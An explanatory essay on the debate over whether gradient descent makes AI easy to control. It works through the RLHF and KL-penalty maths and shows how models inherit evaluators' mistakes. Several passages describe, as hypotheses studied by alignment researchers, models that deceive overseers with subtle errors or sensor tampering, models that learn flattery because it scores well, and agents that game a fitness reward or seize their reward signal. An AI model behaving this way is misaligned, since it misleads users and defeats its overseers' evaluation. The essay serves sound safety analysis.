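# Why gradient-based control of AI cannot exceed the quality of the training signal

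## What is the case that neural networks are easy to control?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Developers choose a way to score the network's behaviour, run the network on many examples, and let an algorithm called gradient descent adjust the parameters automatically, shifting each one slightly in whatever direction improves the score. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are trained with some version of this procedure.

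Some researchers conclude that AI systems should be much easier to control than people or animals, since nobody can adjust a brain by gradient descent. Others reply that gradient descent only pushes a network toward a better score, so the result can be no better than the judgments behind the score. People use this reply to make at least three claims of very different strength, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what happens during training.

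### How training changes a network

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses huge quantities of existing text, which supplies the right answer at each position. The loss measures the model's error. For a single token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

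To lower the loss, the algorithm needs to know which way to move each parameter. Backpropagation works this out. It starts from the loss and goes backwards through the network layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the loss would change if each parameter rose by a tiny amount while the others stayed put. This costs only a few times as much as running the network once, even for a network with hundreds of billions of parameters. Gradient descent then takes a small step:

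θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the full set of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of sensitivities that backpropagation produced, and η is a small step size. The formula subtracts ∇L because it points toward higher loss. In discussions of AI control, however, "the gradient" usually means the improving direction, which is the small change to every parameter that most improves the specified score. This direction is best only for a small step from the current parameters, so training repeats the calculation many times on fresh examples.

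Pretraining produces a model that continues text well but doesn't necessarily answer questions helpfully. Developers therefore add further training stages, which also use gradient descent but get their scores from a different source. In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model write sample answers, and gradient descent raises the probability of those answers using the same loss as in pretraining.

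Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses comparisons in place of sample answers. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Raters cannot judge every answer that training will generate, so developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the usual formula turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

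P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores two points higher than B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 88 per cent. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded comparisons. Developers then train the model they actually want to improve. This model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers usually penalise the policy for straying too far from the model they began with.

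In reinforcement learning, the reward can also come from automatic tests. A program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or whether code passes its tests. No person looks at the individual answers, although people chose the problems and decided what the tests would check.

The training signal is the set of labels, comparisons or rewards from which the algorithm computes its updates. The evaluator is whatever produces that signal, whether a person, a reward model, another AI model or a test program. A model's prior is the set of tendencies it has before a given training stage, which come mostly from pretraining and from what its architecture learns easily.

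### The white-box argument

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the AI research group EleutherAI, set out the argument in September 2023 as part of a case against pausing AI research. She begins with feedback loops. Nobody gets a complex system exactly right the first time, so aligning one (making it pursue what its designers intend) requires the ability to judge its behaviour, choose a correction and apply it. This feedback loop works poorly with children and pets. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Scanners pick up only coarse traces of their activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. Parents have to work from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and they have no guarantee that a correction will push the child the way they want.

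She calls an artificial network a white box because developers can read and overwrite every number in it. Backpropagation finds the best direction to change the weights "on any criterion we specify", and nobody can do anything similar to a brain. According to the white-box argument, this access makes a network much easier to align than a human or an animal.

Quintin Pope made a similar argument in 2023, in the same debate over a pause. He was already a prominent critic of pessimism about AI. That September, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he won a $50,000 first prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable and departs from human values. Pope argues that developers can precisely determine a model's learning objective. They control all of the data, decide the reward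 for each action, and can test the finished model in millions of situations. By contrast, a brain learns from a mixture of prediction error and internal reward that is hard to untangle, and a school or government can alter only a small part of what a person sees and hears. Pope adds that AI is also easier to study, since an experimenter can restore a model to its exact earlier state and try something else.

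In November 2023, Pope and Belrose published an essay, "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes and disputes several of its central passages in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, and Mikhail Samin (2023) quotes and disputes others in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*.

In its boldest passage, on deception, Belrose and Pope write that if an AI system secretly plans to kill people, gradient descent will make the plan less likely, because the circuitry behind it "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance". They reason that a plot takes up parameters that could instead be used to raise the score. Backpropagation covers every parameter, whether or not any human knows what it is for, so successive updates should repurpose the plotting circuitry.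 Belrose's earlier version relied on a related premise, that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and a secret plot adds complexity without raising the score.

Byrnes's counterexample is that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain does not necessarily overwrite it. He guesses that brains edit desires through a much cruder learning process than gradient descent. If so, the argument would still hold for present language models but would be weaker for AI built more like a brain. Belrose replied under Byrnes's post that her argument does not depend on systems resembling language models. She thinks it holds more or less wherever developers use some form of white-box optimisation.

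A more recent version of the contrast with biology replaces evolution with dog breeding. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* points out that a breeder must wait generations for a chance variation that improves behaviour, while gradient descent optimises every weight on each training example. Gradient descent should therefore be far more efficient at removing an unwanted habit, such as attacking strangers.

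Belrose notes that animals have a crude white-box system, since their innate reward circuitry updates their neural connections directly. In humans, this system reliably produces empathy for friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge, even though its reward signals must be simple enough to fit in the genome and are easy to trick. Learned reward models are far more sophisticated, so Belrose argues that they should instil stable motives at least as well. Belrose and Pope add in their joint essay that human values cannot be very complex, since children pick them up within a few years. They think human values are easy enough to learn that a decent but imperfect training signal will do.

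Much of the first public response addressed the separate question of whether access to the parameters amounts to understanding them. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares (2023) argued that there is a huge gap between having the weights and knowing what goes on inside the network, and that interpretability research is too slow to close it. Byrnes argued similarly that if a language model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation of why it did not output "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left could explain the fault fairly quickly. He also granted that developers can inspect every weight and run gradient descent on all of them, and proposed dropping the terms "white box" and "black box".

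Pope replied in the comments under Soares's post that the argument has almost nothing to do with interpretability. He said the claim is that optimisation with access to a system's internals controls it better than optimisation without that access, even when the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works. This clarification is fair and answers the objection, but it also makes the argument depend more on the score. An engineer who relies on the optimiser alone has only the score to go by, whereas one who understood the network could notice that it was doing the wrong thing for reasons no score had captured.

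### Who supplies the criterion

Backpropagation improves a network on any criterion, but people have to specify that criterion. Pope is right that developers can determine the objective precisely, in the sense that they can assign any reward to any action, but choosing the right reward is a separate skill. Suppose raters compare summaries of a book that none of them has read. Their comparisons still yield definite rewards, and gradient descent will optimize the network for those rewards, but the calculation includes no check of the summaries against the book.

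Samin's objection concerns the loss function. He fully expects gradient descent to find networks with low loss, but he doubts that the loss function people can design will represent what they value. He also worries that a network could score well while pursuing a goal other than the one the reward expresses. Only the first concern is about the quality of the training signal, and it would remain even if every network pursued its reward exactly.

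Automatic tests have this difficulty too. A commenter on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* argues that large-scale reinforcement learning of AI agents makes alignment harder, because it rewards models for the consequences of their actions and developers struggle to set exactly the right constraints.

Belrose's premise was that murder plots don't help a model earn good human feedback, and she is very likely right. The premise is much weaker for a confident tone that hides a guess, or for an error placed where the rater will not look. When a deceptive habit does raise the score, gradient descent will strengthen it as efficiently as it was supposed to remove it.

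Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, made the most careful version of this reply in a comment under Byrnes's post. He concedes that developers have white-box access and better control over the training environment and the reward than anyone has with humans, and that evolution is a misleading analogy in many respects. He also thinks AI systems should have little trouble imitating human value judgments. But he argues that training them on what looks good to human evaluators, rather than on what those evaluators actually want, may produce systems that learn to deceive their overseers systematically, for instance by making subtle errors that trick them into giving too high a score or by tampering with the sensors they rely on. He writes that "good priors won't save us" if looking good systematically gets more reward than being good.

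This responds to the second half of the white-box argument. A model may find human values easy to learn, and may even start with a tendency to act on them. But if acting on them scores lower than convincingly pretending to, each further update weakens that tendency. Marks allows that developers could stop training before the model has learned to deceive, but he would then want a stronger case that its alignment was already robust enough to stop there.

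Marks also has a second worry. If raters press a thumbs-up button exactly when they are happy throughout training, a model that values people's happiness and a model that values button presses would earn identical rewards. The reward doesn't distinguish between them, so here the prior does matter. Marks thinks it far from obvious which one the prior favours, since both ideas are similarly simple to a model that knows enough about the world. Pope would probably answer as he did to Soares, that human values are easy features to connect to decisions, so a model on any natural path of learning becomes aligned before it becomes capable of destroying civilisation. Soares had originally complained that a model can predict what humans want without caring about it. Neither man offers an experiment in the exchange that would settle the question.

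The comparison with animals also fails to settle whether neural networks are easy to control. Byrnes observes that an RLHF reward model approximates the preferences of adult humans, which are quite different from the innate drives that shape a child. He says that anyone who thinks the reward model captures those preferences well should argue for that directly, and that he might even agree. Samin objects that a child is born disposed to want the kinds of things its parents want, so rather clumsy rewards are enough. An alien child disposed to find goodness in sorting pebbles could learn the family's language from the same rewards and still care mainly about pebbles. The human case therefore shows that a poor signal can be enough for a suitable learner. Whether a pretrained language model is a suitable learner depends on its prior, and access to its weights does not answer that question.

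Marks also says he is very optimistic about the safety of language models not much smarter than the smartest humans, and that he fears systems well beyond that. The joint essay does extend its case to superhuman AI, as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in the same thread. It argues that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. The disagreement is therefore sharpest over work that evaluators can no longer check themselves.

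### Three claims that go under one name

The slogan that training is only as good as its signal depends on what "good" means. Here it means meeting the intended standard, which is what the designers would endorse if they knew all the relevant facts, as opposed to what the evaluator scores highly. For the book summaries, the intended standard is the preference of someone who had read the book carefully.

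The weakest version of the slogan, the indistinguishability claim, is that training cannot choose between two behaviours that the evaluator always scores alike. If a summary with an invented chapter and an accurate one always get the same score, training on those scores won't favour the accurate one. The model may still write accurate summaries, but that would be because of its prior. Marks's thumbs-up button is an example.

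The copying claim is that training reproduces the evaluator's systematic errors. These are mistakes that recur in recognisable circumstances, so a model can learn to predict them. If raters reliably prefer the more confident of two summaries, the model will learn to write confidently whether or not it has grounds to. Marks had this case in mind when he said that good priors would not help.

The strongest claim is the ceiling claim, that a trained model cannot do better than its evaluator by the intended standard. Students sometimes surpass their teachers, which is a reason to doubt it, but students have other sources of information, and so does a model trained on much of the internet.

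The ceiling claim does not follow from either the indistinguishability claim or the copying claim. Where the evaluator cannot tell two behaviours apart, the prior may happen to favour the better one. Evaluators also make random errors, such as slips of attention, which a model cannot learn because they follow no pattern. A model could therefore learn the raters' taste for confidence in full and still write better summaries than any they could have picked out themselves. The copying claim would then be true and the ceiling claim false.

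## What information about the designers' intentions reaches the parameters?

Of the three claims, only the indistinguishability claim has a general proof. The proof depends on what goes into a single update, so it helps to write out an update for each kind of training signal.

### Labels, comparisons and rewards

Take a label first. Suppose the text so far reads "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "Canberra", 0.2 to "Sydney" and 0.1 to everything else. The network computes these probabilities from a raw score z for each token. When the loss is −log p, gradient descent pushes each raw score by an amount proportional to

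(1 if the token is the label, otherwise 0) − (the token's current probability)

If the label is "Canberra", its raw score gets a push of +0.3, "Sydney" gets −0.2, and the other tokens share −0.1. Backpropagation then uses these pushes to compute a gradient for every parameter. If the person who wrote the sample answer thought the capital was Sydney, and so made that the label, the same formula pushes "Sydney" up by 0.8 and "Canberra" down by 0.7. The wrong label produces the larger push because the model already assigned a fairly high probability to the right answer. The fact that Canberra is the capital enters the calculation only if the label is "Canberra".

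Comparisons train the reward model, and the loss is again −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose answer A over answer B, the improving direction is

(1 − P) × (∇r(A) − ∇r(B))

This raises A's score and lowers B's, and the change is larger when the reward model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, derives the loss and points out that only differences between scores matter. If 70 per cent of raters prefer A, the updates cancel out once the reward model also predicts 70 per cent, which puts A ahead of B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same even if the majority was wrong, for example because only the other 30 per cent noticed an invented chapter.

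Disagreement on this scale is normal. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) collects figures from earlier work on RLHF, in which pairs of raters agreed with each other 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Raters agreed with the researchers running the studies 77 per cent of the time in one case and 63 per cent in another.

Reinforcement learning has no correct answer to copy. The policy writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the evaluator returns a reward R. The aim is to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π(y|x)·R(x,y) over all possible answers, where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to y. Only π depends on the parameters, so calculus treats R as a plain number. Because ∇π equals π·∇log π, the improving direction becomes an average over the policy's own answers:

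E[(R − b) ∇log π(y|x)]

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the change to the parameters that would make answer y more likely, and b is a baseline, usually an average of recent scores. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average, because probabilities add up to one and so their changes add up to zero.

One common method samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average score of the other answers as the baseline. If three answers out of four pass a test, each of those three has a baseline of 2/3 and gets a push of +1/3, while the failing answer gets −1. If all four pass, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert notes that such methods apply the same push to every token in an answer. So if a solution reaches the right number because two errors cancel out, both errors get a positive push. Some developers train process reward models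 to score each step separately, but this requires a person or an automated system to judge the steps.

All three updates combine a calculation about the network with a signal from outside it. Backpropagation finds exactly how to change the parameters to make a token, a score or an answer more likely, which is the access Belrose and Pope meant. The label, the choice or the reward determines whether to move in that direction or away from it, and how far, so better access to the parameters cannot correct a wrong label.

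### Why intentions alone change nothing

Let U(x,y) be how well answer y meets the intended standard. U does not appear in any of the formulas above, so it can affect an update only by first affecting the label, the comparison, the reward, or the choice of what to train on.

Suppose two laboratories train models to summarise books. One wants accurate summaries, and the other wants summaries that satisfy people who will never read the book. They start from the same parameters and use the same prompts, settings and raters. The raters have not read the books, and they give any summary the same score for both laboratories. Every chance event is fixed in advance to be the same for both, including the order of the prompts, the random draws that pick each word and the raters' lapses of attention. Let θ_t be the parameters after t updates.

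1. Before training, both laboratories have the same θ_0.
2. If they have the same θ_t, the same prompt and the same random draws, their models write the same summary.
3. The raters give that summary the same score.
4. The update is a fixed calculation on θ_t, the prompt, the summary and the score, so both laboratories get the same θ_(t+1).

By induction, their parameters agree after every update. The same is true for any other set of chance events, so the two laboratories have the same distribution of trained parameters despite their different intentions.

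The shared model may still happen to suit both laboratories. The proof fails if their intentions lead them to do anything differently. A laboratory that cared about accuracy would probably pay raters to read the books, or at least discard a run if the model kept inventing chapters. It might also choose a different starting model. Intentions reach the parameters by these routes, but the parameters cannot hold more information about the intentions than the routes supplied, a principle called the data-processing inequality.

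Equal scores don't freeze a model in place, either. Consider a toy policy with one adjustable raw score for each possible answer, and suppose the evaluator gives answers A and B the same above-average reward R. Under plain gradient ascent, the logarithm of the odds of A over B changes at a rate of

(π(A) − π(B)) × (R − average reward)

A model that mostly wrote accurate summaries before training would write them even more often afterwards, and one that mostly invented chapters would invent them more often. In a real network, updates on other prompts can also change how often each response appears, because all prompts share the same parameters. Any shift comes from the starting model and the way the network generalises, since accurate summaries don't score higher than summaries with invented chapters.

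### How much information is in a score?

A pass/fail reward has two possible values, so each episode (one complete attempt at a task) yields at most one bit of information from the evaluator, and yields a full bit only if the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 90 per cent, the average result carries 0.47 bits, and at 99 per cent it carries 0.08.

Pretraining is a much richer source of information than reinforcement learning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts pretraining, which provides a loss at every token, with reinforcement learning, which provides a single score, often just success or failure, after an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

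Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines tested one consequence of this using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning even with very few added parameters, as the researchers had expected on information-theoretic grounds. A set of reading notes on the work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), gives the arithmetic. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which yields at most 320,000 bits, or one per attempt. The smallest LoRA on a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million adjustable values, more than enough to store them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on 5.3 million episodes, so the pass/fail results would fit in less than 0.7 megabytes.

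These numbers limit the white-box argument. Gradient descent can adjust all 8 billion parameters, but 320,000 verdicts contain too little information to determine what each one should be. A reward model doesn't remove this limit. It can give finely graded scores, but everything it learned about its raters came from their comparisons. Lambert describes the standard early recipe as using around 100,000 prompts, with a pair of answers for each. One choice per pair provides at most 100,000 bits, about the size of a 2,000-word plain text file.

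The number of bits is a poor measure of their importance, though. If pretraining has already produced two well-formed behaviors, a few bits may be enough to select one. This would help explain why reinforcement learning changes models so much with so little information. It also means a small but consistent error in the scores can matter.

Much of a model's information about human intentions therefore comes from pretraining text, in which people explain what they want, complain when they don't get it and correct each other's mistakes. Byrnes notes that this text becomes behaviour in an unusual way. When the next letter in the training text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. People can watch somebody do something without becoming more likely to do it themselves, but a pretrained model picks up human habits simply by predicting them. The same text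 contains flattery, sales talk and bluffing, so the model picks up those habits too.

### When the evaluator and the prior disagree

The penalty for straying from the starting model preserves part of the prior. Developers usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

D_KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

Here π0 is the model before reinforcement learning and π is the policy in training. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and large if the policy often gives answers that π0 almost never gives. The training objective is to maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β is a positive number that the developers choose. Increasing β keeps the policy closer to π0, even where moving away would increase the reward.

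This problem has an exact solution. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, derives it in a few lines. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This requires R(x,y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)] to be the same for every answer y. Rearranging gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, π* is the best policy, π0 is the starting model and R is the evaluator's score. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. The solution is unique for any β above zero. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether R comes from human preferences or an automatic test.

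Korbak and colleagues read the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The starting model π0 is a prior belief about which answers to give, and the exponential of the reward R acts as evidence. The intended standard can influence the result through π0, R or the developers' choice of β. Korbak and colleagues also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever answer scores highest, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

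For example, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The starting model favours an honest answer over a pleasing one by 9 to 1, but the evaluator scores the pleasing answer 0.2 higher. Training multiplies the starting odds by exp(−0.2/β). With β = 0.2, this factor is exp(−1), or 0.37, so the odds fall to 3.3 to 1 and the probability of the honest answer falls from 90 to about 77 per cent. With β = 0.05, the factor is exp(−4), or 0.018, and the probability falls to about 14 per cent. If the evaluator had scored the answers equally, the odds would stay at 9 to 1 for every β.

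| β | Honest answer's share, prior odds 9 to 1 | Honest answer's share, prior odds 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 77% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 64% |
| 0.02 | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The pleasing answer wins once its score advantage exceeds β times the natural logarithm of the prior odds against it. Because of the logarithm, a good prior protects less than it seems to. Raising the odds from 9:1 to 99:1 makes them eleven times better, but it lets developers lower β only by about half before the pleasing answer wins.

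By the same rule, the penalty is good at suppressing bizarre behaviour but much worse at suppressing ordinary human failings that were already common in the pretraining text. Suppose a third possible answer offers the rater a bribe, and the starting model's odds of giving it are one in a million compared with the honest answer. With β = 0.05 and the same 0.2 advantage in score, those odds rise to only about one in 18,000. The bribe would need an advantage of 0.69 to draw level with the honest answer, whereas the pleasing answer needs only 0.11.

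Even this protection assumes that the evaluator never gives a bizarre answer an enormous score by mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies evaluators whose errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore. KL penalties do not solve the problem then, because a policy can get very high rewards from a few vastly overrated answers while staying close to the starting model.

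### Does reward only shape habits?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has the best-developed objection to reasoning about training in terms of what scores highest. His *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that trained models do not generally pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each update strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, which were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because no earlier update strengthened an interest in buttons. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods like the one above, which do not plan ahead using a model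 of the world.

Turner argues that training that selects for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that care about reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it did not produce people who care mainly about genetic fitness. He also argues that if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Reward therefore cannot favour an agent that seeks reward over one that seeks the goal or red objects.

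Turner uses the same indistinguishability claim to show that the scores do not favour an agent that cares about reward. However, they do not favour one that cares about the intended goal either. Which one emerges depends on the prior. Turner has since become somewhat less confident on this point. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he defends the original essay but concedes that he had not appreciated how much language models know before reinforcement learning begins. They already have the concept of reward from pretraining, so they may have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser.

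Turner's other essay from 2022, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, bears more directly on flawed evaluators. Turner thinks one popular strategy is extremely hard and unnecessary. The strategy is to find a score that still captures what people want however hard an AI system optimises it, and then make the system care about that score. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer can teach a dog to stand on its hind legs by first rewarding it for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. For Turner, the hard problem is to predict and control how a system generalises from the signals it receives.

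In the comments under her essay on the pause, Belrose similarly says that internalising a goal means roughly continuing to pursue it in new situations, which makes it a question about generalisation. She sees no reason to think that neural networks are biased toward deceptive generalisation, and she regards running a gradient-based optimiser as "sufficient for good-enough alignment". Together, these arguments suggest that an evaluator's mistakes may do little harm if the prior is good and developers don't optimise too hard.

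The dog example refutes one crude version of the claim that training is only as good as its signal, because it shows that a reward can be useful without matching the intended standard at every moment. The trainer rewards lifted paws at first, but knows what standing looks like and stops giving those treats once they have served their purpose. The intended standard reaches the dog through this changing schedule. Someone who could not tell a standing dog from a sitting one could give the same first treats but would not know when to move on. Similarly, two models that start with identical parameters and receive identical updates end up identical, whatever their designers intended.

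The KL formula also doesn't depend on a model wanting reward. It describes how probabilities change, and it applies equally to a model with no goals. If pleasing answers consistently score higher, training makes them more likely, and the user gets flattery whether or not the model wants reward. One commenter on Turner's follow-up asks why it matters whether a system optimises reward or just does the things that score well, since the two differ mainly when the system can overwrite the reward itself. Another commenter suggests that OpenAI's o3 model tries to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what the user intended. Turner's distinction is important for predicting whether a system would seize control of its reward, but it is much less reassuring to someone who wants honest advice on a business plan.

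### How much optimisation is limited optimisation?

The argument from limited optimisation is stronger. Optimisation can be limited by the KL penalty, whose weight is β, or by stopping training early. In an idealised procedure where each update multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(0.1·R) and then rescales, the result after t updates is the KL-regularised optimum with β = 1/(0.1·t), so stopping early has the same effect as the penalty. In the business-plan example, the honest answer has 77 per cent of the probability after 50 updates, loses its lead after about 110, and has 14 per cent after 200. Real networks do not follow this curve exactly, but a consistent difference in score has more effect the longer training continues.

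Developers still have to decide when to stop training. The evaluator's average score doesn't help, because it rises throughout the example. To stop at update 50 rather than 200, developers need other evidence about the intended standard, such as a careful expert's assessment of a sample of the answers.

Limited exploration offers further protection. Turner observes that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy generally require an agent to try everything, which no real agent does. A policy learns only from the answers it produces, so it cannot learn to exploit a weakness in the evaluator that it never encounters. In the experiment with 320,000 attempts, an answer with a probability of one in a million would most likely never appear. Over 5.3 million episodes it would appear about five times, and each high score would make it slightly more likely. A flattering answer with a probability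 of one in ten would appear about three times in every batch of 32. Limited exploration, like the KL penalty, therefore prevents rare exploits far better than it prevents flattery.

These safeguards have weakened since Belrose and Pope wrote in 2023. The standard recipe then came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts and a KL penalty. In early 2025, DeepSeek published a recipe for its R1 model that repeats reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the model stops improving. Lambert reports that developers have since rapidly increased the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, particularly for coding agents. He also reports that KL penalties have become less common and that many recipes for reasoning models omit them. Without a penalty, only limited training time and exploration keep the policy from learning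 whatever behavior scores highest.

More reinforcement learning is not necessarily worse. Much of the growth has been in mathematics and programming, where automatic tests supply the reward, and the formula amplifies correct preferences just as strongly as mistaken ones. If the evaluator in the business-plan example had scored the honest answer 0.2 higher, β = 0.05 would have raised that answer's share from 90 to 99.8 per cent. The effects of reinforcement learning can also be fairly contained. Lambert cites Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers ran this stage only on mathematics prompts while maintaining its abilities elsewhere. The added optimisation magnifies any preference in the evaluator's scores, so the evaluator's quality matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023.

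Byrnes considers where this trend could lead in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience rather than from human text. Byrnes agrees, and thinks the main reason to trust present models would not apply to such agents. He is willing to take a chatbot's kind behaviour as some evidence that it means no harm, because it inherited its habits from people. An agent trained mostly on reward would not have inherited those habits. In terms of the formula, π0 would no longer start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of honesty, and the reward would have to supply nearly all the information about the designers' intentions.

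Silver and Sutton propose to build rewards from measurable quantities. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Byrnes answers that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or could force the user to exercise. He also worries about agents that do not pursue their reward. He gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug that would activate the brain's reward system, because the person has already learned to value other things. Turner used much the same example as a reason to worry less, since it shows that a mind trained by reward does not have to end up pursuing it. For Byrnes it shows that a programmer who writes a reward function cannot predict what the agent will end up wanting. More accurate scores would not remove this second worry.

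Silver and Sutton suggest that users report how satisfied they are, so that developers can use the reports to correct the reward function over time. This would probably catch a tracker on a paint shaker quite quickly, but not a fitness plan that left the user feeling pleased while it slowly damaged their knees.

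## Does training copy an evaluator's mistakes or correct them?

Suppose an evaluator marks answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and misjudges ten of them. If the ten mistakes are slips of attention, nothing about a question shows whether the evaluator will slip on it. A model trained on these marks therefore does best by answering all 100 questions correctly, even though the evaluator will mark only 90 of its answers as correct.

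Now suppose the ten questions are the only ones about percentages, and the evaluator makes the same mistake on every one. A model that can recognise a percentage question can score 100 by giving the answer the evaluator wrongly expects to those questions. The number of wrong marks is the same, but the model's true accuracy falls from 100 to 90 per cent because it can tell which questions the evaluator mismarks.

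A model may also have only a rough idea of where the mistakes fall. If it can pick out a group of 25 arithmetic questions that includes all ten mistakes, only 40 per cent of the marks in that group are wrong, so correct answers still score best. If it can narrow the group to 16, ten of the 16 marks are wrong, and the model scores best by giving the wrong answer to all 16. Its true accuracy then drops to 84 per cent, below the evaluator's 90, because it makes the evaluator's mistake on six questions that the evaluator marks correctly.

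| Smallest group the model can recognise | Wrong marks in it | Highest-scoring behaviour | Evaluator's score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 10% | Answer everything correctly | 90 | 100% |
| 25 questions | 40% | Answer everything correctly | 90 | 100% |
| 16 questions | 62.5% | Give the wrong answer to all 16 | 94 | 84% |
| The 10 questions | 100% | Give the wrong answer to all 10 | 100 | 90% |

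The same thing happens when the evaluator supplies labels instead of marks. Within a group that the model cannot divide further, the updates cancel once each answer's probability matches its share of the labels. In the first row of the table, the model therefore ends up giving each correct answer a 90 per cent probability. If it always outputs its most probable answer, it makes no mistakes. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it makes as many mistakes as the evaluator, though on different questions.

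This all applies to new questions of the same kind. A large network trained repeatedly on the same 100 questions can memorise every wrong label, even a random one, but that doesn't help it predict the evaluator's mistakes on new questions.

### Training on labels that are mostly wrong

Neural networks can learn even when most of their training labels are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures plus increasing numbers of pictures with random labels. With 100 random labels for every reliable one, a network still classified 91 per cent of test images of handwritten digits correctly. On small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 85 per cent with ten random labels for every reliable one.

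A random label for a digit is right one time in ten. So with 100 random labels for every reliable one, the correct digit received about 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit about ten. That lead of one percentage point was enough for the network to learn the correct digit, because the pushes from random labels roughly cancel out over a large batch while the pushes toward the correct digit add up. Rolnick and colleagues checked this explanation by calculating the average push as if each batch were infinitely large, and found that accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased. With ordinary batches, the network needed more data as the noise increased. It needed 2,000 reliable labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy when there were ten random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

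Another experiment used lopsided noise. It had 20 noisy labels for every reliable one, and one particular wrong digit was made more and more common. Accuracy hardly fell until that digit was about as common as the correct one, and then it dropped. When the two are equally common, the labels give the network no reason to prefer the correct digit. The experiment stopped there, but if the wrong digit had become the most common label, the network would presumably have learned to output it.

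The noise in these experiments could depend on which digit an image showed but not on anything else about the image, so a network could not learn that, for instance, untidy sevens tend to get the wrong label. That puts the experiments near the top of the table, where theory also predicts robustness. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that with K categories and errors spread evenly among them, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data accumulate, if the proportion of wrong labels is below (K−1)/K. This limit is 90 per cent for ten categories and 50 per cent for two.

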